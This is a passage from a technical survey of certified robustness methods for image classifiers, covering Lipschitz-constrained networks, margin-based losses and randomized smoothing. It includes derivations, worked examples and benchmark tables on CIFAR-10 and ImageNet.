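(b₁ + b₂)² + 2b₁(c − b₁) + 2b₂(−c − b₂) = c² − (c − b₁ + b₂)².

This never exceeds c², so ρ = 1 works. LipSDP finds the exact constant, 1, where the product of norms gives 2.

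Finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which a matrix built from the unknowns must have no eigenvalue of the wrong sign. Solvers can find its global optimum, but the computation grows quickly with the network's size. Fazlyab and colleagues offer versions that use from one weight per layer to about n² weights for n hidden units.

The n² version adds an inequality for each pair of units, and that inequality can fail. Suppose one ReLU's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's from −1 to 0. The two inputs change equally, but the outputs change by 1 and 0, which the pair inequality rules out. Fazlyab and colleagues report that this version's bounds nearly match lower bounds on the true Lipschitz constant, but only the versions without pair inequalities give proven bounds.

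*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) later reduced the computation by splitting the one large matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones, which helps most in deep networks. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), methods based on LipSDP still scale much worse than multiplying norms.

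Measuring the Lipschitz constant more accurately also doesn't make the network less sensitive. Ordinary training doesn't penalize a large constant, so even the exact value would often give a tiny certified radius.

### Three ways to build in a known constant

If every layer has norm at most 1, the whole network has L ≤ 1, so L doesn't need to be measured. An orthogonal matrix, one with WᵀW = I, meets this condition without shrinking its input, because ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖². Gradient descent doesn't keep matrices orthogonal by itself, but designers can correct this through the loss, the formula for the weights or the optimiser.

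Parseval networks, which Cisse and co-workers introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the loss for each weight matrix W, proportional to the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, written ‖WᵀW − I‖². Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step of the right size on this penalty turns each singular value σ, the stretching factor along one of the matrix's main directions, into σ(3 − σ²)/2. A value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one step and 0.995 after two. But the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality again, and only a few of these corrections are practical per update. The matrices therefore end up only close to orthogonal, and norms slightly above 1 multiply across layers. For twenty layers of norm 1.05, the product is 2.65.

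A parameterisation removes the excess altogether. Training adjusts a free matrix θ, and a fixed formula converts θ into a weight matrix W that always meets the constraint. The Cayley transform, which Trockman and Kolter applied to image networks in 2021, first forms A = θ − θᵀ, so that Aᵀ = −A, and then sets

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

For such an A, zᵀAz is zero for every vector z, so (I + A)z and (I − A)z both have squared length ‖z‖² + ‖Az‖². This means I + A never shortens a vector, so its inverse always exists. Given any x, let z = (I + A)⁻¹x. Then Wx = (I − A)z has the same length as (I + A)z = x, so W is orthogonal for every θ.

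Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL), by Prach and Lampert (2022), need no matrix inverse. They rescale the columns of θ:

W = θD^(−1/2),

where D is diagonal and its ith entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of M = θᵀθ. To see that W has norm at most 1, write

‖θx‖² = Σ M_ij x_i x_j ≤ Σ |M_ij| (x_i² + x_j²)/2 = Σ D_ii x_i².

The inequality holds because |x_i x_j| is at most (x_i² + x_j²)/2, and the last step uses the symmetry of M. Substituting x = D^(−1/2)z gives ‖Wz‖² ≤ ‖z‖². If the columns of θ are at right angles, W is exactly orthogonal. Otherwise W shrinks some vectors, so part of the allowed sensitivity goes unused.

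Convolutions, which apply one small set of weights at every position in an image, complicate both methods. The Cayley approach uses a Fourier transform, which splits a convolution into a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency, and makes each of those matrices orthogonal. This requires many inversions in every training step. The block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer of Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, lowers the cost with the formula

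W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This matrix is a reflection. It reverses the part of a vector that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged, so the vector keeps its length. If V has few columns, the matrix to invert is small.

The third option is an optimiser that keeps the matrix orthogonal at every step. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, start from an orthogonal X, remove the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality, and multiply X by exp(A), where A is a small matrix with Aᵀ = −A. The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal and so is the product.

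The matrix exponential normally takes a lot of computation. But large networks use small learning rates, so A is usually tiny, and I + A + A²/2 is close enough when the norm of A is below 0.05. For somewhat larger steps, the optimiser adds one or two more terms. The approximation errors would build up over time, so the optimiser resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the data.

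LipNeXt also avoids convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. This computation is stable at low numerical precision, which made networks with billions of parameters practical.

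### Why ReLU wastes the allowance

The certificate for a network with L = 1 is calculated as if the score could fall by one unit per unit of distance. Where the actual slope is lower, the certificate underestimates the distance to the class boundary. The ideal score therefore has slope 1 wherever possible, so that its value equals that distance.

Orthogonal layers preserve the gradient's length, but a ReLU that outputs zero removes its part of the gradient. If ten successive ReLU layers each removed half of the gradient's squared length, its length would fall to 1/32. The same loss occurs in a two-layer network that computes |x|. Scaling each layer down to norm 1 gives |x|/2, which halves the margin and the certified radius.

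GroupSort, by Anil and co-workers (2019), replaces ReLU with an operation that divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values in each group in descending order. With groups of two, it sends (a, b) to (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Sorting only rearranges the values, so the gradient keeps its length. To compute |x|, the first layer produces (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and a last layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 returns |x|. Both linear layers have norm 1, so the product bound is now exact. Leino and colleagues found that sorting in pairs gave substantially higher certified accuracy than ReLU.

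ReLU works better when a layer also passes its input on directly. For example, x − 2·relu(x) equals −|x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Murari and co-workers that networks of such layers can approximate any single-output function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a closed, bounded region. The problem therefore comes from plain stacks of linear layers and ReLUs.

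### Losses that enlarge the margin

A known Lipschitz constant L is enough to compute a certified radius, but that radius may be close to zero. With L fixed, training has to enlarge the margin to increase the radius.

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) builds the certificate into the training loss. It adds √2·L·ε to every logit except the true class's before computing the usual loss. If the true class still has the highest logit, its original margin exceeds √2·L·ε, so the prediction is correct and certified at radius ε.

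GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues, adds an extra class that means "not certified". In its simplest form, the extra class's logit is the second-highest original logit plus √2·L·ε. For logits of 2.1, 1.4 and −0.5 with L = 1, the extra logit is 1.97 at ε = 0.4, so the first class has the highest logit and the prediction is certified. At ε = 0.5 the extra logit is 2.11, which exceeds 2.1, so the prediction is not certified. Because the extra class is never the correct label, the ordinary loss penalises every training input that lacks a certificate.

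GloRo recomputes the product of norms from the current weights instead of fixing L in advance, and training lowers the product along with the loss. On CIFAR-10 the bound fell from the order of ten million to 15.8. A search for steep directions found a slope of 11.0, so the true constant lies between 11.0 and 15.8. Leino and colleagues estimate that using 11.0 in place of 15.8 would have raised certified accuracy from 58% to 64%. Since the true constant is at least 11.0, measuring it exactly would add no more than that.

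They also show that one constant for the whole input space need not be too crude, even though a network may be steep in places where no data lie. If a two-class network can be certified at radius ε on a finite set of points using a separate local constant at each, then points of different classes must be more than 2ε apart. A function that measures the distance to the boundary midway between the classes has slope 1 everywhere, and it classifies and certifies the same points with a single global constant. As with the existence theorem for intervals, the proof does not show how gradient descent could find such a function, or guarantee that it classifies new images well.

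Enlarging the margins on some images can limit the margins on others. Lai and colleagues prove that a network with a small L can't lower a margin-based loss indefinitely on a large training set. A loss that always rewards more margin may therefore use the network's limited capacity on easy images. Their logit annealing loss multiplies the usual loss by a power of (1 − p), where p is the probability assigned to the true class after a handicap, so images with comfortable margins soon contribute little to training. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, this loss raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.284.

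### Results on images

The usual test radius for these networks is an ℓ2 distance of 36/255, about 0.14. The CIFAR-10 results below come from Leino, Lai and Hu and their colleagues.

| Network | Size | Generated training images | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo (2021) | 8 layers | none | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million parameters | none | 74.6% | 61.4% |
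| AOL (2022) | 136 million | none | 71.6% | 64.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | none | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | none | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | none | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 4 million | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 512 million | 4 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |

GloRo improved on the best earlier deterministic result by about seven points, and it certified the whole test set in 0.4 seconds. Of the two methods it replaced, one took 5.8 seconds and the other took 42 minutes. Randomized smoothing, which the next section covers, certified more images but took over ten hours.

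Since then certified accuracy has risen by 23 points, but little of that gain comes from the layer formula. Lai and colleagues tested seven kinds of layer in one architecture, with the same loss and the same generated images, although memory limits forced them to use fewer layers for some kinds. Certified accuracy ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. The generated images alone raised BRONet's certified accuracy by almost eight points. The main advantage of BRO layers or LipNeXt's optimiser is therefore that they need less computation, which permits larger networks.

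The ranking also changes with the radius. At 108/255, AOL certifies 49.0% of the images, more than any other network in the table trained without generated images. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt certifies 43.3%, and its smaller version 45.9%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop in larger networks to overfitting on a small training set. Training with generated images raises their figure to about 55%.

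ImageNet is much harder. At 36/255, Hu and colleagues report these figures:

| Network | Size | Generated training images | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | none | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | none | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 2 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | none | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | none | 57.0% | 41.2% |

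LiResNet, an earlier network from the same research group, uses a GloRo-style penalty on the Lipschitz constant. GloRo itself was tested only on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where it certified 22.4% of the images. BRONet later certified 29.0%, and LipNeXt 35.0%.

Larger networks can certify more, but at this radius a small gain in certified accuracy takes many more parameters. The largest LipNeXt has more than twenty times as many parameters as BRONet and certifies only half a percentage point more than the version of BRONet trained with generated images. LipNeXt's advantage is clearer at the much larger radius of 1, where it certifies 22.4% with a standard accuracy of 41.0%, while LiResNet certifies 14.2% with a standard accuracy of 18.8%.

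### Does the constraint cost accuracy?

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) states the usual objection to Lipschitz constraints, which is that they lower accuracy on unaltered inputs and rule out using existing trained networks.

Béthune and co-workers argued in 2022 that constraining a network's Lipschitz constant to 1 doesn't limit which class boundaries it can draw. If a classifier has a finite Lipschitz constant L, dividing its logits by L gives a classifier with constant 1 that assigns every input the same class. So in principle, constrained classifiers can be as accurate as unconstrained ones. Accuracy drops when the network is also trained for a large margin, and the settings of the loss function determine how much accuracy it gives up for a larger certified radius. AOL's high certified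 accuracy at radius 108/255 and low standard accuracy fit this account.

But this argument is about functions, and a particular architecture may be unable to represent the rescaled function within its norm limits. Norm limits halved the slope of the |x| network, for example. The argument also doesn't establish how much data training needs to find a boundary that is both accurate and far from the images.

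Work on generated data suggests that the shortage of training images accounts for part of the gap. Adding 4 million generated images raised BRONet's standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.6% to 87.2% and its certified accuracy by about eight points. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy. At that rate, going from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to 4 million, which is more than six doublings, would add over 30 points. The much smaller actual gain means that either generated images help much less than real ones or the benefit of more data levels off.

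LipNeXt's 92.7% on CIFAR-10 shows that a constrained network can be accurate on a small benchmark. The constraint may still lower accuracy, since an unconstrained network might also benefit from 512 million parameters and the extra images. On ImageNet, LipNeXt's 57.0% with 2 billion parameters is far below what much smaller ordinary networks achieve.

Zhang and colleagues try to keep the existing network and refuse suspicious inputs. If a change of size at most ε has altered the class, the altered input lies within ε of a point with a different class, so its margin is at most √2·L·ε. Refusing every input with a margin that small catches all such attacks. But the method needs a usable L, and for ordinary networks they substitute a local estimate, which supports a certificate only when it is large enough. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every attack tested, with certificates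 for 62% to 82% of them. However, one detector also rejected 93.6% of unaltered images at ε = 0.5, which fell to 32.2% when the network was adversarially trained.

### Why the guarantees weaken in ℓ∞ distance

Covering an ℓ∞ change of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 because of the conversion factor √n. This is slightly more than 108/255, the radius at which the largest LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of the images, so it can certify at most 55.8% against ℓ∞ changes of 2/255. The narrower network in the 2026 verification competition, trained for ℓ∞ changes, reached 66.04%. At 8/255 the required ℓ2 radius is 1.74, four times the largest radius reported in these CIFAR-10 tests. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so even an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers an ℓ∞ change of only about 0.66/255.

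One could instead limit the Lipschitz constant in ℓ∞ distance directly. The norm of a matrix is then its largest row sum of absolute weights. Both layers of the running example have norm 2, so the product is 4, while the true constant is 2. The product gives a certified ℓ∞ radius of 0.3/4 = 0.075, the same as IBP. Leino and colleagues also found the product loose in ℓ∞ distance and left that case to other methods. Orthogonal matrices don't help here, because the only linear maps that preserve all ℓ∞ lengths reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, so they cannot mix features.

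Zhang and co-workers proved in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) that tighter estimates alone would not remove the difficulty. They considered networks that alternate linear layers of ℓ∞ norm at most 1 with activations of Lipschitz constant 1 applied to each unit separately, as ReLU is. The limitation can be seen by taking lists of d zeros and ones as inputs and adding up how much a unit's value changes when each entry is flipped on its own. For a first-layer unit, this total is at most the sum of its absolute weights, which is at most 1. A unit in a later layer combines such units using weights whose absolute values also sum to at most 1, so its total is at most 1 too, and the same holds for the final score at any depth.

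If the network must detect whether the list contains at least one 1, flipping any single input of the all-zero list must change the sign of the score. These d changes in the score sum to at most 1, so at least one is no larger than 1/d. The scores before and after that flip have opposite signs, so one of them is within 1/(2d) of zero. The certified radius at that point is therefore at most 1/(2d). For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, this limit is 1/6,144.

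Yet the score max(x₁, …, x_d) − 1/2 answers the same question with an ℓ∞ constant of 1 and a certified radius of 1/2 at every such input. The proof does not apply to this score because the maximum compares units instead of treating each separately. The GroupSort activation can compute the maximum by sorting, so it removes this obstacle to ℓ∞ certificates, although training must still find good weights.

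## How does adding random noise certify an answer?

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier with the majority vote of its answers on many noisy copies of the input. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of those copies, so it can shift only a few votes, whatever the classifier computes. The method therefore produces a certificate without using the network's weights directly, whereas interval and Lipschitz methods compute theirs from the weights, which training usually has to adapt to the method.

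### The certified radius

Let the base classifier f be any classifier. For an input x, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give to x + z, where the coordinates of z are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The user chooses σ and uses the same value for every input.

Suppose f gives the most likely class with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns the same class for every change of Euclidean length below

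R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.933) is about 1.5. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.05, the radius is 0.73. With two classes, pB = 1 − pA and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The base classifier f may still be fragile, so anyone who wants the protection has to use g's vote.

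### Why the worst case is a half-space

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Let A be the set of inputs that f assigns to the winning class. A noisy copy of x falls in A with probability pA. When an attacker moves x by δ, its noisy copies shift by δ too. We need the smallest possible probability that a shifted copy falls in A, given only that the probability before the shift was pA.

At the point x + v, the density of the moved cloud divided by that of the original cloud is

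exp(δ·v/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)).

This ratio depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance. The worst possible A therefore consists of the points furthest in the opposite direction, where the ratio is lowest, up to a total probability of pA. These points form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Any other set with the same original probability swaps some of these points for points with a higher ratio, so the moved cloud falls in it more often. The same reasoning gives the best statistical test between two hypotheses, a result known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

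The boundary of this half-space lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x, and the attacker moves the centre of the cloud ‖δ‖ closer to it. The moved cloud then falls in A with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above 1/2, and the class keeps its majority, as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(pA).

Since the half-space is a possible base classifier, pA alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. Cohen and colleagues also showed that the vote probabilities guarantee protection only against perturbations within an ℓ2 ball.

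Lecuyer and co-workers introduced smoothing as a provable defence under the name PixelDP and used it to train the first certifiably robust ImageNet classifier. They took their inequalities from differential privacy, the study of how to add noise to statistics so that changing one person's record barely alters the distribution of the published result. In 2018, Li and co-workers derived a stronger bound from information theory. Cohen and colleagues later proved a radius much larger than Lecuyer's and moderately larger than Li's.

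### Smoothing is also a Lipschitz bound

Write p(x) for the probability that f gives some fixed class to a noisy copy of x. The half-space argument shows that

Φ⁻¹(p(x + δ)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ,

and the same argument with the two points exchanged limits the rise. The function Φ⁻¹(p(x)) therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, and *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) both proved versions of this result, which holds for any function with values between 0 and 1.

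With several classes, a change δ lowers Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most the same amount. The prediction therefore stays the same as long as ‖δ‖ is less than the radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

A proof by gradients shows why Φ⁻¹ is the right scale. The slope of p is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density, and a half-space reaches this limit. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so by the chain rule the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) with respect to the input is at most 1/σ. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies this argument to encoders, which are networks that turn an input into a vector of features, and obtains the same constant for a score computed from those features.

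Smoothing therefore provides a known constant for any base classifier, even a discontinuous one. But the margin becomes hard to compute, because nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large neural network. Users have to estimate it by sampling.

### From votes to a certificate

The procedure of Cohen and colleagues first classifies a few noisy copies of the input, typically 100, and takes the most frequent class as the candidate. It then classifies many new copies, typically 100,000, and counts how many are assigned to the candidate class. The second batch has to be new because the candidate was chosen for its high count in the first, so that count tends to overstate how often the class occurs under noise.

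The count gives a lower confidence limit on pA, the value of pA at which a count at least as high would occur with probability α, usually 0.001. If the limit exceeds 1/2, the procedure certifies the candidate with radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise it abstains. Apart from floating-point rounding errors, the chance of returning a radius within which g is not robust is at most α.

To keep the statistics simple, the procedure uses 1 − pA as its upper bound on pB. This misses some valid certificates when the votes are spread over many classes. If the true probabilities were 0.45 for the winner and 0.10 for the runner-up, the theorem would give a radius of 0.58σ, but the procedure would abstain because no class has a majority.

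Let σ = 0.1 in the running example. Noise of this size almost never switches off either ReLU near (1, 0), so a noisy copy keeps its class if its second coordinate stays above −0.15. That threshold is 1.5 standard deviations below zero, so the probability of keeping the class is pA = Φ(1.5), about 0.933, and the certified radius is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. This equals the base network's true radius because the class boundary near the input is a straight line, which makes the base network behave like the worst-case half-space.

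Sampling lowers the certified figure. The table gives the result when the count comes out at its expected value and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Votes for the class | Lower limit on pA | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 933 | 0.905 | 0.131 |
| 5,000 | 4,666 | 0.922 | 0.142 |
| 100,000 | 93,319 | 0.931 | 0.148 |

The certified radius must be at least 0.141 to cover the square of allowed ℓ∞ changes. Smoothing typically fails to certify the square with 1,000 noisy copies. About 5,000 copies are just enough, and 100,000 leave a small margin. The product of layer norms certified the square without any sampling.

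### The ceiling set by the number of samples

The number of noisy copies limits the radius that can be certified, because even a unanimous vote does not prove that pA = 1. If all n copies receive the same class, the lower limit on pA is α^(1/n), so the radius is at most σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With α = 0.001, this maximum is 2.46σ for 1,000 copies and 3.81σ for 100,000. A radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 copies, and 5σ about 24 million. In practice, certifying much larger changes requires more noise, which makes the input harder to classify.

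The error rate has much less effect, because the number of copies needed for a given ceiling grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Going from one error in a thousand to one in a million doubles that number. In the running example with 100,000 copies, the stricter rate lowers the radius from 0.148 to 0.147. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes significantly more samples. The logarithmic growth weakens the second point, but the first still holds for anyone who needs an absolute proof, since no number of samples brings the error rate to zero.

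A deployed system also has to estimate the vote each time it makes a prediction. Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds to make each ImageNet prediction from 100 noisy copies of the image. Their rule abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can force frequent abstentions by bringing the vote near a tie, even though the true majority does not change.

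### Making the base classifier tolerate noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if that classifier assigns the right class to most noisy copies. The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. A noise vector with n coordinates typically has length σ√n, which is about 97 for a full-size ImageNet photograph at σ = 0.25, while the certified radii at this noise level are below 1.

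Networks trained without noisy images classify poorly under this much noise. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) applied standard smoothing with σ = 0.5 to networks trained with and without such images. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained with noise correctly classified and certified 63.4% of images at radius zero, compared with 8.4% for those trained without it. On ImageNet, the figures were 56.5% and 0.4%.

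Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images. Salman and colleagues added adversarial training, but aimed the attack at the vote over noisy copies instead of the base classifier. Their attack lowers the average probability of the true class over those copies. An attack that raises the average loss instead can favor a change that leaves the majority intact. Suppose one change leaves nine copies out of ten with a true-class probability of 0.9 and lowers the tenth to one in a million, while another lowers all ten to 0.4. The average loss is higher for the first change, 1.48 against 0.92, but only the second threatens the majority.

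Denoising avoids retraining the classifier. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) places a network that removes noise in front of an existing classifier and treats the pair as the base classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models are image generators that learn to recover clean images from noisy ones at many noise levels. The method looks up the noise level that matches σ, rescales the noisy image, runs the diffusion model once and classifies the result.

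Image generation normally runs a diffusion model hundreds of times, but a single pass worked better here because repeated passes tend to add realistic details that were not in the original image. Training on the whole range of noise levels also helped. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, a classifier was correct 60.1% of the time when the images were first cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that noise level, and 72.3% of the time when they were cleaned by a standard diffusion model.

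### Results on images

Carlini and colleagues collected the best ImageNet results reported for each method, choosing the noise level separately for each radius. In the table, DRT is a 2021 method that trains several networks together. The standard accuracy is that of the classifier used at radius 0.5.

| Method | Standard accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.5 | Certified at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
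| PixelDP (2019) | 33.0% | 16.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 67.0% | 49.0% | 29.0% | 12.0% |
| Salman and colleagues (2019) | 65.0% | 56.0% | 37.0% | 20.0% |
| *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) | 60.0% | 33.0% | 6.0% | not reported |
| DRT (2021) | 52.2% | 46.8% | 39.8% | 23.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues (2022) | 82.8% | 71.1% | 38.1% | 13.1% |

The diffusion model helps most when the noise is moderate. At σ = 1, which the largest radius requires, it often produces an image of another class. Part of its advantage at small radii comes from a classifier pretrained on more data. When Carlini and colleagues used a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, without adapting it to denoised images, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 63.0% to 55.7%.

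Smoothing still certifies far more ImageNet images than the best Lipschitz networks. At radius 1, Carlini and colleagues used it to certify 54.3% of 1,000 sampled images, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. Differences in training data make the comparison uneven but seem unlikely to explain a gap this large.

More recent methods have not clearly beaten this result. In the 2026 comparison by Lin and colleagues, which leaves out diffusion denoising, the strongest method that samples real votes is UCAN, from 2025. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, it certifies 58.9% at radius 0.5 and 50.1% at radius 1, while Carlini and colleagues had reached 67.8% and 54.3% at the same noise level. On CIFAR-10, UCAN certifies 74.0% at radius 1, much more than the other sampling methods. However, it adds different amounts of noise to different coordinates, so its certified region is an ellipsoid, and its radius is comparable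 with the others only if it measures the ellipsoid's shortest half-axis.

### The cost of sampling

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on a 2018 graphics card. Hardware has since become faster, but larger base classifiers have offset much of the gain. The diffusion model and classifier of Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 images per second. At that rate, 100,000 noisy copies of one image take about two minutes, and certifying the 10,000 test images takes two weeks on one processor. The copies are independent, so they are easy to process in parallel, as Cullen and colleagues point out, which shortens the wait without reducing the total computation.

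Smoothing takes more computation when a model gives many answers at once. In image segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel, and the confidence limits have to hold for many pixels together. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, cite one smoothing method that uses 153,600 noisy copies and takes 1,204 seconds per image. They report that their own Lipschitz network is about 600 times faster than smoothing methods with comparable certificates.

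Voracek's 2024 method can reduce the number of samples needed without weakening the guarantee. Its confidence limits remain valid however often one checks them, so sampling can stop as soon as the answer is clear. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the method reduced the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, with almost the same certified accuracy.

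### A substitute for sampling that loses the guarantee

Lin and colleagues propose Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS), which avoids most of this computation. LBS replaces all layers but the last with a linear approximation around x and calculates how Gaussian noise would spread through it. It also treats the last layer's weights as slightly uncertain. It then approximates the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. LBS draws the 100,000 samples from this distribution, which takes little computation, and uses the usual confidence limit to turn them into a radius. This reduces the time to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet.

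Lin and colleagues say that this preserves the formal guarantee, but their argument does not establish it. The confidence limit covers only the error from drawing a finite number of Dirichlet samples, not the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the network's real votes. They bound the error from replacing normally distributed logits with a Dirichlet distribution, assuming the logits vary little, but they do not subtract this error from pA. They give no bound for the error of the linear approximation.

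That second error can be large. Take the score

s(x) = 0.5 − 10·relu(x − 0.1)

at x = 0, with σ = 0.5. The score turns negative when x exceeds 0.15, so the real vote has pA = Φ(0.3), about 0.62, and the true radius of the smoothed classifier is 0.15. But the slope at x = 0 is zero. In the linear approximation, noise never changes the answer, and 100,000 unanimous samples would give a radius of 1.9.

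The published results suggest that such errors are common. On the networks trained without noise, real sampling certified 8.4% of the CIFAR-10 images and 0.4% of the ImageNet images at radius zero, while LBS certified 85.4% and 67.0%. Certification at radius zero requires little more than a majority for the correct class, and 100,000 real votes are enough to estimate that class's share to within about half a percentage point. So for most of the images that LBS certifies, the certified class has no clear majority among the real noisy votes. The linear approximation assumes small noise, but at σ = 0.5 a CIFAR-10 noise vector has a length of about 28. The LBS figures are therefore estimates from an approximate model and are not comparable with certified accuracies.

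### Why ℓ∞ guarantees shrink with dimension

Gaussian smoothing protects against changes within an ℓ2 ball, so covering ℓ∞ changes of size ε takes a radius of ε√n, as it does for Lipschitz networks. Three papers from 2020 showed that using another kind of noise mostly doesn't improve protection against ℓ∞ changes.

The main obstacle appears with any noise that is independent across coordinates and has standard deviation σ in each. If the base classifier adds up the n coordinates and compares the sum with a threshold, an attacker who raises every coordinate by ε raises the sum by nε, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√n. The attack therefore shifts the sum by ε√n/σ standard deviations. For large n the sum is close to normally distributed whatever the shape of the noise, so the attack succeeds once ε√n/σ exceeds about Φ⁻¹(pA). A smoothing certificate must hold for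 every base classifier with the same votes, including this one, so it cannot cover an ε much above σΦ⁻¹(pA)/√n.

Kumar and co-workers proved that the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for this kind of independent noise. Blum and co-workers showed that, even with general noise, protecting arbitrary base classifiers against ℓ∞ changes of size ε requires a standard deviation proportional to ε√n in nearly every coordinate. Yang and co-workers found a similar limit for all methods that use only the base classifier's votes. A method that also used the classifier's structure could in principle do better, but it would lose the generality that makes smoothing attractive.

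For ε = 8/255 and pA = 0.99, the calculation with the sum gives a minimum σ of 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 on full-size ImageNet photographs, even though brightness runs only from 0 to 1. High resolution partly compensates for this. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images remain recognisable under more noise, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Enlarging a photograph four times in each direction multiplies √n by four, but averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels also divides the noise by four. The loss is worst when the coordinates carry separate information.

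Converting ℓ2 certificates to ℓ∞ can still give competitive results at small ε. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes of 2/255. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of the test images at that radius, with 91.2% standard accuracy, using a classifier adapted to denoised images. Their certified accuracy nearly matches that of the narrower network in the 2026 verification competition, and their standard accuracy is higher. At radius 1.75, which just covers changes of 8/255, Salman and colleagues certified about 25%, compared with about 35% for networks trained with intervals.

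### Applying the radius to a sequence

Smoothing works without changes on a recurrent network, a state-space model or a transformer. The Lipschitz constant of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ however many steps the model takes, so the error does not build up from step to step as it can with intervals. Each noisy copy requires one run over the whole sequence.

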